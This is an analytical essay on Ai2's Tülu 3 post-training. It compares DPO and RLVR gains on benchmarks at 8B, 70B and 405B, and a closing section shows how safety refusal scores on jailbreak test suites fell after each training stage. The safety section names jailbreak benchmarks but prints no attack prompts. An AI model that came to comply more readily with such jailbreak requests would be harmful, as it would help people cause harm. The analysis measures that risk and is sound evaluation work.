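With a lower learning rate, each update changes the weights less. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training could move the weights. By this measure, they could move about half as far in the 70B run as in the 8B run, and about a quarter as far in the 405B run if its mix was about as large as the 70B one. This difference is a reason not to attribute a smaller gain from DPO to model size alone. It doesn't mean that DPO changed the larger models' behavior by proportionally less, since the same small change to every weight can have a larger effect in a larger network.

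### Gains at each size

Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B DPO* lists the scores of all three models before and after DPO. Several benchmarks are new since Tülu 2. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions, and PopQA tests knowledge of facts about people and things, many of them obscure. DROP consists of questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, each counted as solved if any of ten attempts passes the tests, and HumanEval+ adds stricter tests.

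| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 (+21.1) | 26.3 → 49.6 (+23.3) | 30.4 → 49.8 (+19.4) |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 (+8.3) | 82.1 → 82.6 (+0.5) | 82.4 → 85.0 (+2.6) |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 (+9.3) | 55.7 → 67.9 (+12.2) | not tested |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 (+8.1) | 91.1 → 93.5 (+2.4) | 93.6 → 94.2 (+0.6) |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 (+2.8) | 78.9 → 83.3 (+4.4) | 84.4 → 86.6 (+2.2) |
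| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 (0.0) | 48.6 → 46.3 (−2.3) | 55.7 → 55.4 (−0.3) |
| BBH | 67.9 → 65.8 (−2.1) | 82.7 → 81.8 (−0.9) | 88.0 → 88.8 (+0.8) |
| DROP | 61.3 → 62.5 (+1.2) | 77.2 → 74.1 (−3.1) | not tested |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 (−2.3) | 92.9 → 92.4 (−0.5) | 95.7 → 97.2 (+1.5) |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 → 78.6 (−2.8) | 87.3 → 88.4 (+1.1) | 93.3 → 93.9 (+0.6) |
| Published average, with MATH and safety | 60.4 → 64.4 (+4.0) | 72.6 → 75.9 (+3.3) | 77.5 → 79.6 (+2.1) |

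The published averages suggest that DPO helped less as models grew, but they cover different benchmarks. The 8B and 70B averages include twelve benchmarks. The 405B average leaves out DROP and TruthfulQA, and the smaller models made some of their largest gains on TruthfulQA. Ai2 also changed three of the prompts at 405B, using five worked examples instead of none for MMLU, three instead of fifteen for PopQA, and none instead of three for BBH. These changes matter less for comparing gains from DPO than for comparing scores, because Ai2 used the same prompts before and after DPO at each size. Some of the figures also differ slightly between versions, and Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B* refers readers to the updated paper for corrected evaluations.

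On the ten benchmarks that all three models share, DPO's average gain still declines with size, from 3.8 points at 8B to 3.1 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B. Much of this decline comes from MATH, where DPO raised scores at the two smaller sizes and lowered them at 405B. The gains on the other nine benchmarks average 3.0, 2.5 and 2.8 points, with no clear trend by size. The overall average therefore can't show whether the benefit of DPO depends on size, and the individual benchmarks are more informative.

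**AlpacaEval 2.** DPO had by far its largest effect here. In percentage points, the gain was greatest at 70B. In log-odds, the better measure for win rates, it fell steadily:

| Size | Points gained | Share of losses removed | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 21.1 | 24% | 1.27 |
| 70B | 23.3 | 32% | 1.01 |
| 405B | 19.4 | 28% | 0.82 |

DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 3.6 at 8B, 2.8 at 70B and 2.3 at 405B. Treating each win rate as a simple proportion of the 805 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.17 for the fall in the log-odds gain from 1.27 at 8B to 0.82 at 405B. Chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain a fall that large, though it could explain either the fall from 8B to 70B or the fall from 70B to 405B on its own.

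For Tülu 2, by contrast, Hu and colleagues found nearly the same log-odds gains from 7B to 70B against the same opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. In percentage points, the Tülu 3 models also gained more at 8B and 70B than Tülu 2 models of similar size, although the two evaluations treat length differently.

The 405B model gained less from DPO than the 70B model did. It was 4 points ahead before DPO but almost level afterwards, at 49.8% against the 70B model's 49.6%. Perhaps the 405B model had less to learn from its preference pairs, or Ai2 might have found better settings if it had been able to search for them.

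On IFEval, the 8B model gained 8.3 points and the 70B only 0.5. With 541 prompts, the difference between these gains is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The 70B model still had room to improve, since Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 on the same test. But the 8B mix included 19,890 pairs on following exact conditions, the skill IFEval measures, and Ai2 left these out of the 70B mix. The larger gain at 8B could be due to its lower starting score, its data, or both. The 405B model gained 2.6 points, but the difference between that and the 70B gain could easily be due to chance.

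GSM8K is the clearest case of a gain from DPO that shrinks with model size. The two larger models already solved more than 90% of the problems before DPO, so they had less room to gain points. But the share of errors that DPO removed also fell, from 34% at 8B to 27% at 70B and 9% at 405B, and the change in log-odds fell from 0.52 to 0.34 and then 0.10. The gain at 405B was about eight more correct answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance.

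**MMLU and TruthfulQA.** On MMLU, the 70B model gained most from DPO, whether the gain is measured in points, errors removed or log-odds. On TruthfulQA, the 70B model gained 2.9 points more than the 8B model despite starting 9 points higher. Both results count against the idea that DPO helps smaller models more, though the TruthfulQA evidence is weak because the benchmark has only 817 questions.

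On BBH and HumanEval, DPO lowered the 8B model's scores by about 2 points and slightly raised the 405B model's. The HumanEval changes involve only a few of its 164 problems. The BBH change is stronger evidence because the benchmark has thousands of questions, though the prompts differed. Together with the GSM8K and IFEval results, these changes suggest that DPO moved the larger models' scores less in either direction. Across the seven shared benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2, MATH and safety, the average absolute change was 3.8 points at 8B, 1.7 at 70B and 1.2 at 405B. High starting scores or the lower learning rates could produce this pattern.

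### UltraFeedback against Ai2's own mix

Lambert and colleagues compared DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Tülu 2, with DPO on their best mix for each model size. Switching to the new mix raised the average score by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B.

These differences are large compared with the total effect of DPO. With the best mixes, DPO raised the published average by 4.0 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. If the experiment used a comparable average, UltraFeedback alone would have raised it by about 2.2 points at 8B and not at all at 70B. The gain would then be 2.2 points smaller at 70B than at 8B with UltraFeedback, but only 0.7 points smaller with the best mixes. Whether DPO appears to lose its value in larger models therefore depends heavily on the preference data.

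Lambert and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the answers in UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023. They argue that these answers came from models weaker than the 70B model they were training, so the answers had more to offer an 8B model. This is plausible, but DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers rather than simply teaching it to imitate the preferred one. A pair might therefore still be useful when both answers are worse than what the model can already write.

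*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests this possibility. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The number hardly changed when both answers had three headings, and it fell to 1.1 when the answer with two headings was preferred. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the answers, and followed it far beyond the number of headings in either one.

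A second experiment is closer to the question about UltraFeedback. The researchers removed all answers by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better, and trained two Llama models on what remained:

| Model | Average before | After SFT on the preferred answers | After DPO on the pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

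Both models got worse when trained to imitate the weak answers, but improved when trained to prefer them to even weaker ones. So the fact that UltraFeedback's answers were worse than the 70B model's own isn't a sufficient explanation. Still, the stronger model gained only 0.6 points, half as much as the weaker one, which fits the explanation from Lambert and colleagues. A 0.6-point difference between two models is slight evidence, though.

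The study then applied the idea to Tülu 3. It kept the 8B SFT checkpoint and the prompts, but replaced the pool of models with two small ones. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct generated every preferred answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct generated every rejected one. No model rated the answers, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's answers would usually be better. Generating the data took about 6% as much computation as it had originally, and the resulting model matched Tülu 3 8B on average over 11 benchmarks.

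The study also found that the preferred answers did not have to be better than the model's own, but they could not be much worse. Once they were good enough, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers mattered most. This suggests refining the earlier explanation for UltraFeedback, because its preferred answers may have been good enough for the 8B model but often too poor for the 70B. The experiments used 3B and 8B student models, so this remains a guess about 70B.

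The same reasoning would apply more strongly at 405B. If Ai2 drew its answers mainly from models of around 70B, as in the earlier mixes, most of the answers would have come from models weaker than the one being trained. That could help explain why the 405B model lost its lead on AlpacaEval 2. Testing this would require running DPO at 405B on pairs of varying quality, and Ai2 has published only one DPO result at that size.

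When Ai2 replaced UltraFeedback, it changed the prompts as well as the quality of the answers. The new mixes were several times larger and included many prompts with checkable conditions, and the 70B mix also had the additional WildChat prompts. The new mixes still included 41,635 prompts from UltraFeedback. Since using more unique prompts improved DPO at 8B, part of the 3.3-point gain at 70B may have come from having more prompts.

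### The learning rate at 70B

Lambert and colleagues also tried different learning rates at 70B while holding the data fixed. On one mix, changing the rate raised the average from 71.14 to 74.35. On another, the rate that had done worse on the first mix did better.

The difference of 3.2 points is as large as the released 70B model's entire gain from DPO, while the average gains at the three sizes differ by at most 1.6 points on the shared benchmarks. A poor choice of learning rate could therefore create an apparent size effect or hide a real one. Ai2 had much less room to search for a good rate at 405B than at 8B and 70B, so the gain measured at 405B is better read as a minimum for what DPO can achieve at that size.

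The reversal on the second mix means that the best learning rate depends on the dataset. Ai2 therefore can't find one rate per model size and use it to compare datasets fairly, because a single rate may favor the dataset it suits. The 3.3-point gain at 70B in the UltraFeedback comparison is almost the same size as the change from the learning rate. Unless both datasets had a well-chosen rate, some of that gain may come from tuning rather than the data.

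Given this uncertainty, the Tülu 3 results show no consistent trend in the benefit of DPO as model size increases. The gain on GSM8K and the log-odds gain on AlpacaEval 2 both shrank with size, the MMLU gain peaked at 70B, and the average gain without MATH stayed roughly level. The strongest result is that DPO still more than doubled the odds of winning on AlpacaEval 2 at 405B, with little tuning and possibly with data from weaker models. DPO therefore still works on very large models, but a decline in its benefit like the one in log-odds could come from the model's size, its preference pairs or its learning rate.

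## Tülu 3, 2024 to 2025: verifiable rewards and the larger gain at 405B

When Ai2 released the 405B model on January 30, 2025, it wrote that RLVR "improved the MATH performance more significantly at a larger scale", comparing 405B with 70B and 8B. It described this as similar to findings by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Ai2 (2025) repeated the statement in its February newsletter. If the pattern holds generally, tests on small models underestimate what RLVR can do for large ones, and a developer who tested the method only at 8B might wrongly drop it. The released scores support the statement for these three training runs, but they are much weaker evidence that size caused the difference.

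### MATH after each stage

Ai2's model card for the 405B model lists the MATH scores of all three models after every stage:

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | DPO gain | RLVR gain | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +10.5 | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +8.6 | +0.7 | +9.3 |
| 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | −3.5 | +7.4 | +3.9 |

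RLVR added more than four times as many points at 405B as at 8B, and more than ten times as many as at 70B. The models rank in the same order on two other measures. RLVR removed 18% of the remaining errors at 405B, 3% at 8B and 2% at 70B, and it raised the log-odds by 0.32, 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. But the gain did not grow steadily with size, since the 70B model gained less than the 8B model despite being about nine times as large. The only evidence for a size effect is therefore the single run at 405B.

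The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, which makes it more precise than most of the other benchmarks. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.7 points for a score of 60% and about 1 point for a gain, which combines two scores. The 405B gain is more than seven standard errors above zero, compared with 1.7 for the 8B gain and 0.7 for the 70B gain. The 405B gain exceeds the 70B gain by 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so luck in the choice of problems can't explain the difference. The 1-point difference between the 8B and 70B gains could easily be luck. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, and Ai2 published only one run per size.

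The last column of the table shows that the combined gain from DPO and RLVR shrank as model size increased, from 12.2 points at 8B to 9.3 at 70B and 3.9 at 405B. The increase in log-odds also shrank, from 0.52 to 0.38 to 0.17. The share of errors removed was highest at 70B (20%) but again lowest at 405B (11%). DPO had made the 405B model worse at math, so its combined gain was the smallest even though it gained the most from RLVR.

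### How much of the gain is recovery

DPO lowered the 405B model's MATH score by 3.5 points, more than three standard errors, after raising the scores of both smaller models by about 10. RLVR then raised the 405B model's score by 7.4 points, 47% of which recovered the loss from DPO. The 405B model led the 70B model by 9.7 points after SFT, trailed it by 2.4 after DPO and led by 4.3 after RLVR.

Recovering lost points is probably easier than gaining new ones. The SFT checkpoint could already solve these problems at least some of the time, so DPO had presumably made correct solutions less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them. RLVR has plenty to reinforce when a model still produces correct answers fairly often. The KL penalty didn't help the recovery, because it pulls the model toward the DPO checkpoint, which scored lower than the SFT checkpoint.

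It is unclear why DPO hurt only the largest model. No program checked the solutions in most of the preference pairs, but this was also true at the sizes where MATH scores rose. Two possible causes, neither of them an effect of size itself, are the lack of tuning at 405B and the use of preferred answers from models that were weaker at math.

The 3.5-point drop is a net figure. The model may have lost more than that on some problems during DPO while learning to solve others, in which case RLVR could have recovered more than 3.5 points. Ai2 released all three checkpoints, so anyone with enough hardware could check this by running each one on the MATH test and counting how many of the problems the model gained through RLVR had also been solved by the SFT model.

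Recovery does not explain the whole gain, though. Subtracting the full 3.5 points leaves 3.9, which is 3.2 points more than RLVR added at 70B (about 2.4 standard errors) and 2.2 points more than it added at 8B (about 1.6 standard errors). A size effect could therefore be real but much smaller than the total gain suggests.

Meta's own chat models give another way to judge where each Tülu model stood before RLVR, since Meta built them from the same pretrained bases:

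| Size | Meta's Instruct model | Tülu 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 42.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70B | 56.4 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405B | 66.6 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

After DPO, the 405B model scored 6.7 points below Meta's model built on the same base, and RLVR brought it just past that level. The 8B model was already level with Meta's after DPO, and the 70B model was well ahead. RLVR improved the 405B model the most and the 70B model the least. With only three models, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it fits the explanation that RLVR recovers a shortfall left by the earlier stages better than it fits a steady effect of size.

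### GSM8K and IFEval

Ai2's claim concerns MATH alone. The other two benchmarks that resemble RLVR's training tasks show no advantage for the largest model:

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 (+3.3) | 93.5 → 93.5 (0.0) | 94.2 → 95.5 (+1.3) |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 (+1.3) | 82.6 → 83.2 (+0.6) | 85.0 → 86.0 (+1.0) |

On GSM8K, the 8B model gained the most points, but it started with the most errors. The relative gains at 8B and 405B were almost identical. RLVR removed 21% of the errors at 8B and 22% at 405B, and raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.27 at both sizes. The 405B gain is less certain than the 8B gain because it is only about 17 more correct answers out of 1,319, or 1.5 standard errors.

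The 405B model's RLVR data contained no GSM8K problems, so any real gain on that benchmark must have carried over from training on competition problems. The 8B and 70B models both trained directly on GSM8K's grade-school problems, but the 70B model's score did not improve.

The IFEval gains are too small to interpret. They amount to seven, three and five more prompts out of 541, each well within one standard error of zero. The 405B model improved about as much as the others even though its RLVR data included no prompts with checkable conditions, so the 1.3-point gain at 8B isn't good evidence that training on such prompts helped.

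RLVR did little on benchmarks other than MATH. Across the nine others that all three models share, the average gain was 0.4 points at 8B, zero at 70B and 0.3 at 405B. The six-task safety average, one of these nine, fell slightly at 8B and 70B and rose slightly at 405B. MATH accounts for about two thirds of the 1.1 points that RLVR added to the 405B model's published average.

### What differed between the runs

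Ai2 changed more RLVR settings than DPO settings between model sizes. The settings appear in the model cards for *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B* and the 405B model, and in Ai2's published training commands. These sources sometimes differ from each other or from the Tülu 3 paper by Lambert and colleagues, and the table shows where.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training prompts | GSM8K, MATH, checkable conditions | same as 8B | MATH only |
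| KL weight β | 0.05 | 0.07 (also 0.7 in the paper) | 0.05 |
| Highest learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Answers per batch | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |
| MATH answers per batch, on average | 56 | 160 | 1,856 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 4 (card, command) or 1 (paper) |
| Limit on answer length, in tokens | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,024 (command, paper) or 2,048 (card) |
| Planned number of answers | 100,000 (card) or 10 million (command) | 100,000 (card) or 400,000 (command, paper) | 300,000 (card, paper) or 400,000 (command) |

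Each step of PPO training uses one batch of answers, in one or more passes. MATH supplied a quarter of the prompts in the mixed set, so a batch at 70B contained about 160 MATH answers on average. At 405B, the batches were larger and every answer was to a MATH problem, so each step used more than 11 times as many MATH answers as at 70B and 33 times as many as at 8B.

All three sizes probably used an 8B value model, although Ai2 presents it as special to the 405B run. The commands load the same 8B reward model at each size but give its scores no weight in the reward, so it apparently served as the starting point for the value model. If so, the value model was the same size as the model being trained at 8B, about a ninth of its size at 70B and about a fiftieth at 405B. A small value model may predict a much larger model's success poorly, which makes learning noisier. This would have held back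 the 405B run, and Ai2 suggests trying larger value models.

The 405B run also ended early because Ai2 ran out of computing time. Ai2 released the last saved checkpoint, from step 75, and noted that MATH scores had not yet leveled off. At 1,856 answers per step, the model had written about 139,000 answers, less than half of the planned 300,000 and about 19 for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. Each step took about 35 minutes, nearly three quarters of it spent updating the weights and most of the rest writing answers. At that pace, 75 steps would take about 43 hours, close to the 46 that Lambert and colleagues report, and all 300,000 answers would have taken about 93 hours.

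So the released score may understate what this recipe can do at 405B. The 8B score was biased upward, because the team chose the final checkpoint partly by its MATH score. Both facts favor Ai2's claim, since the 405B gain might have exceeded the 8B gain by more if the 405B run had finished and the 8B checkpoint had been chosen without looking at test scores.

For the 405B run, Ai2 plotted the verifiable reward, the KL divergence from the DPO checkpoint and the response length against the number of answers the model had written. The reward rose, as it had at 8B and 70B. Ai2 drew no conclusions from the other two curves. A rising reward is only indirect evidence of better math, because all three runs also penalized unfinished answers. An answer cut off at the length limit received −10, a finished but wrong answer 0, and a correct one 10. If 5% of a model's answers are cut off, and it learns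 to finish them within the limit but still gets them wrong, the average reward rises by 0.5, the same increase as if it had turned 5% of its answers from wrong to right.

This matters more at 405B, where the limit was apparently half as long as at the other sizes. The test scores are less affected because the evaluation allows 4,096 tokens. Still, part of the test gain could come from tidier answers, which a program can grade more reliably, rather than from better reasoning.

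### Why RLVR did so little at 70B

The 70B and 405B models began RLVR with similar MATH scores, 62.3 and 59.9, but the 70B model gained only 0.7 points while the 405B model gained 7.4. Because their starting scores were so close, a ceiling can't explain the difference. The 70B model's final score of 63% was also far from the limit for models of its size, since Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, built on a different base, scored 74.3 in the same evaluation.

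RLVR barely changed the 70B model. On the eight shared benchmarks other than MATH and safety, the average absolute change in its scores was 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 at both 8B and 405B. The result therefore provides little evidence of how much a 70B model could learn from verifiable rewards.

An overly strong KL penalty would produce this result, and the paper gives two values for the KL weight, 0.7 and 0.07. At a divergence of 10, a weight of 0.7 would subtract 7 points of reward, most of what a correct answer earns, while 0.07 would subtract only 0.7. The model card and the training command both have 0.07, so 0.7 is very likely a typo. A weight of 0.07 is only slightly higher than the 0.05 used at the other two sizes, which is too small a difference to hold back one model so much more than the others.

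The learning rate doesn't explain the larger gain at 405B either. It was the same for both models, and the planned 70B run had at least twice as many steps as the 405B model completed. But Ai2 raised the 70B learning rate gradually over the first tenth of the run, so if the released checkpoint came from early on, it had trained at a reduced rate for much of that time. The mix of training data is a more likely explanation. Three quarters of the 70B model's training was on tasks other than MATH, and on one of them it had almost no room to improve.

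### Training on MATH alone

Ai2 reports that using only MATH data "yielded better results for larger models", while smaller models benefited from more varied data. It hypothesizes that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialized data. Ai2 published no scores for a 405B run on the mixed data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But by Ai2's account, part of the 405B model's gain came from using only MATH data, a change it did not make for the 8B and 70B models.

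There is a simpler explanation than Ai2's, which is that GSM8K had become too easy. PPO learns from the gap between actual and predicted reward. Suppose the value model predicts the average reward for each benchmark, and the model does as well on the training problems as on the test:

| Before RLVR | GSM8K solved | Average surprise on GSM8K | MATH solved | Average surprise on MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
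| 8B | 84.3% | 2.6 | 42.0% | 4.9 |
| 70B | 93.5% | 1.2 | 62.3% | 4.7 |
| 405B | 94.2% | 1.1 | 59.9% | 4.8 |

Here "surprise" is the average absolute difference between actual and predicted reward, when a correct answer earns 10. At 405B, the predicted reward for a GSM8K answer is 9.4. Correct answers exceed this by only 0.6, and only about one answer in seventeen is wrong and falls short by 9.4. By this measure, an average GSM8K answer carries less than a quarter as much information for training as an average MATH answer at 405B, but more than half as much at 8B, so including GSM8K makes more sense at 8B.

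A real value model makes a separate prediction for each problem, so the true figures would be lower, but the comparison between sizes should be similar. It suggests that how well a model already does on each task matters directly, and size only indirectly. On these figures, the 70B model had nearly the same amount to learn from GSM8K and MATH as the 405B did, which was little from GSM8K and more from MATH. If dropping the easier tasks helped at 405B, it probably would have helped at 70B too, and the difference between the two gains would have been smaller. Ai2 could have tested this by training the 70B DPO checkpoint on MATH alone, which would have taken less compute than another 405B run.

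### A better run at 8B

Ai2 soon showed that the 8B gain depended heavily on the training settings. Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B* describes a new version that started from the same 8B DPO checkpoint and used the same mixed prompts, but replaced PPO with GRPO and had more tuning. The run's name begins with "0204", so it probably dates from February 4, 2025, five days after Ai2 announced the 405B model.

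| | Tülu 3 8B (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 8B (GRPO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 43.7 (+1.7) | 47.8 (+5.8) |
| GSM8K | 87.6 (+3.3) | 90.0 (+5.7) |
| IFEval | 82.4 (+1.3) | 83.9 (+2.8) |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷, falling | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |
| KL weight β | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Answers per batch | 224 | 768 (16 to each of 48 prompts) |
| Reward for an unfinished answer | −10 | 0 |

The 8B model's gain on MATH more than tripled in the new run, although the model size and training prompts were unchanged. In January, the 405B model's gain was 5.7 points larger than the 8B model's. Compared with the new 8B run, it is only 1.6 points larger, or about 1.2 standard errors. RLVR also removed a larger share of errors at 405B (18%, compared with 10% in the new 8B run) and raised the log-odds more (0.32, compared with 0.23). However, 3.5 points of the 405B model's gain only made up for an earlier loss. Measured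 from each model's best earlier score, the new 8B run gained more, 5.8 points compared with 3.9.

The comparison is unfair to the 405B model because its run was barely tuned, while the 8B run was tuned carefully. The larger model might also have gained more with GRPO and a weaker KL penalty. It had written only about 139,000 answers, whereas the released Tülu 3.1 checkpoint came after 1,474,560, roughly 370,000 of them to MATH problems. Larger models may therefore learn faster from each answer even if they don't gain more overall, but the two runs differ in too many ways to establish this.

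It is also not known which change improved the 8B result, because Ai2 switched the algorithm, raised the learning rate, cut the KL weight to a fifth, enlarged the batches and removed the penalty for unfinished answers all at once. Any of these might affect a 70B model differently. When Ai2 published the new 8B model, the 70B model in the family was still the one from November 2024, so Ai2 had not retried RLVR at 70B, where the result was the weakest of the three.

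Recovery is the best-supported explanation for the larger gain at 405B, because it follows directly from the scores. The focus on MATH also very likely contributed, since Ai2 remarked that this focus worked better. The poor result at 70B made the difference between the two sizes look larger than it would have after a more effective run, and the Tülu 3.1 result shows how much a better run can add. A larger pretrained model may well have more mathematical ability for RLVR to bring out, but the three runs don't isolate that effect. The main reason to think the measured gain at 405B could be too low is that the run stopped early.

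### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

Ai2 cited *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, as having found something similar. The report does contain a relevant experiment, but it compares two training methods at one model size. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on math, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size. DeepSeek then compared it with a 32B model made by distillation, that is, by training on answers written by the larger R1. The distilled model did much better on every benchmark.

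*Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained only with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones. It also said that progress beyond the limits of human intelligence may require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

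DeepSeek's result is compatible with Ai2's claim but doesn't establish it. The experiment shows that a 32B model can learn more from a stronger teacher than from its own attempts, which could be true even if reinforcement learning added the same number of points at every size. To show that reinforcement learning adds more at larger sizes, DeepSeek would have had to train models of several sizes with the same recipe and compare each one's scores before and after. R1, a far larger model that DeepSeek also trained with reinforcement learning, doesn't provide that comparison because it was built on a different base model and its training included other stages.

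DeepSeek's 32B reinforcement learning run also lasted more than a hundred times as many steps as Ai2's 405B run, and it started from a pretrained model, whereas the Tülu models had already been through SFT and DPO. The factors that limit a small model over 10,000 steps of learning to reason may therefore not be the ones that determine whether 75 steps add two points or seven.

The advantage of distillation varies between projects. *Scale or Reason?* also cites a comparison by Mistral in which a distilled 24B model averaged 60.71 and a version trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.91. That gap was under 2 points, compared with 13 in DeepSeek's experiment.

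Other work from the same period shows that small models can benefit a great deal from reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, lists successful runs on models from 1.5B to 32B. In one of them, DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning raised a 1.5B model's score above that of OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems generally harder than those in MATH. That model had first been trained on R1's answers, so it began with reasoning habits that the 8B Tülu model lacked. The survey doesn't compare the size of the gains across models, and the projects it covers used different data and starting points. But the small gain that Ai2 first measured at 8B is clearly not a general limit for small models.

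## Tülu 3 safety scores after each stage at three sizes

Between the end of SFT and the end of RLVR, all three Tülu 3 models improved on Ai2's overall average but scored lower on safety. The six-task safety average fell by 7.6 points at 8B, 6.1 at 70B and 1.0 at 405B. These figures are weak evidence that larger models retain their safety training better, because the individual tests show little sign of this between 8B and 70B, and the 405B model started from a lower safety score and trained with different settings.

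### The six tests

Lambert and colleagues built the average from six existing tests. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful. Others are jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. Two tests also contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to catch models that refuse too much.

| Test | Prompts | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests, including some for copyrighted text | Refuse |
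| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, 55% direct and 45% adversarial | Refuse |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 jailbreak prompts | Refuse |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 jailbreak prompts built on HarmBench requests | Refuse |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless adversarial prompts | Refuse the harmful, answer the harmless |
| XSTest | 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts | Refuse the harmful, answer the harmless |

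WildGuard, a language model used as a classifier, labels each response as a refusal or compliance, and a test's score is the percentage of responses with the correct label. The average weights all six tests equally, so one prompt in Do-Anything-Now counts nearly six times as much as one in WildGuardTest.

WildGuard seems reliable enough for this purpose. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compared it with a search for phrases such as "I cannot", and the two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of responses. However, refusal-like wording in a harmful response can mislead classifiers of this kind, according to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026).

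### Safety data in supervised fine-tuning

About 12% of the SFT prompts (110,983 of 939,344) concern safety or other reasons not to comply. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two collections of harmful and harmless prompts, supply 50,000 each. The rest come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply carry out, for example because they are unsafe or lack necessary information. Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting examples like those in CoCoNot helped stop the models from refusing safe requests.

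To measure what each part of the data contributed, the team retrained the 8B SFT model without it:

| 8B SFT data | Safety average | Mean of the other 11 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full set | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Without persona data | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Without math data | 93.5 | 55.0 |

The safety data added 18.4 points to the safety average without lowering scores elsewhere. DPO and RLVR later lowered the safety average by 7.6 points at this size, about two fifths of that gain. Removing WildChat, the collection of real conversations, raised the safety average by 2.1 points but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5. Ordinary chat data therefore also seems to make a model somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests.

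SFT data affected safety scores far more than model size did. With the older Tülu 2 data, SFT on Llama 3 models gave safety averages of 70.7 at 8B and 68.8 at 70B. The Tülu 3 data raised these by more than 20 points each, to 93.1 and 94.4. The team ran the safety-data ablation only at 8B, so the contribution of the safety data at larger sizes is unknown.

### The averages after each stage

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | DPO change | RLVR change | Total change |
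| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 | −7.6 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −5.4 | −0.7 | −6.1 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

DPO caused most of the drop in safety scores at 8B and 70B. In Tülu 2, DPO made toxic outputs rarer at every size, but that test measured hateful text rather than refusals.

The total loss in points shrinks as models get larger, but the average failure rate slightly more than doubled at both smaller sizes, from 6.9% to 14.5% at 8B and from 5.6% to 11.7% at 70B. At 405B it rose only from 12.3% to 13.3%. As with the MATH gains from RLVR, the evidence for a size effect depends on the single 405B run.

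If each prompt is an independent trial, the standard error of a change in the average is a little under 1 point. The 1.5-point difference between the 8B and 70B losses could then easily be chance, and so could the 405B model's total loss and its small gain from RLVR. The 5-point difference between the 70B and 405B losses is too large to attribute to chance. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because jailbreak prompts with similar wording tend to succeed or fail together.

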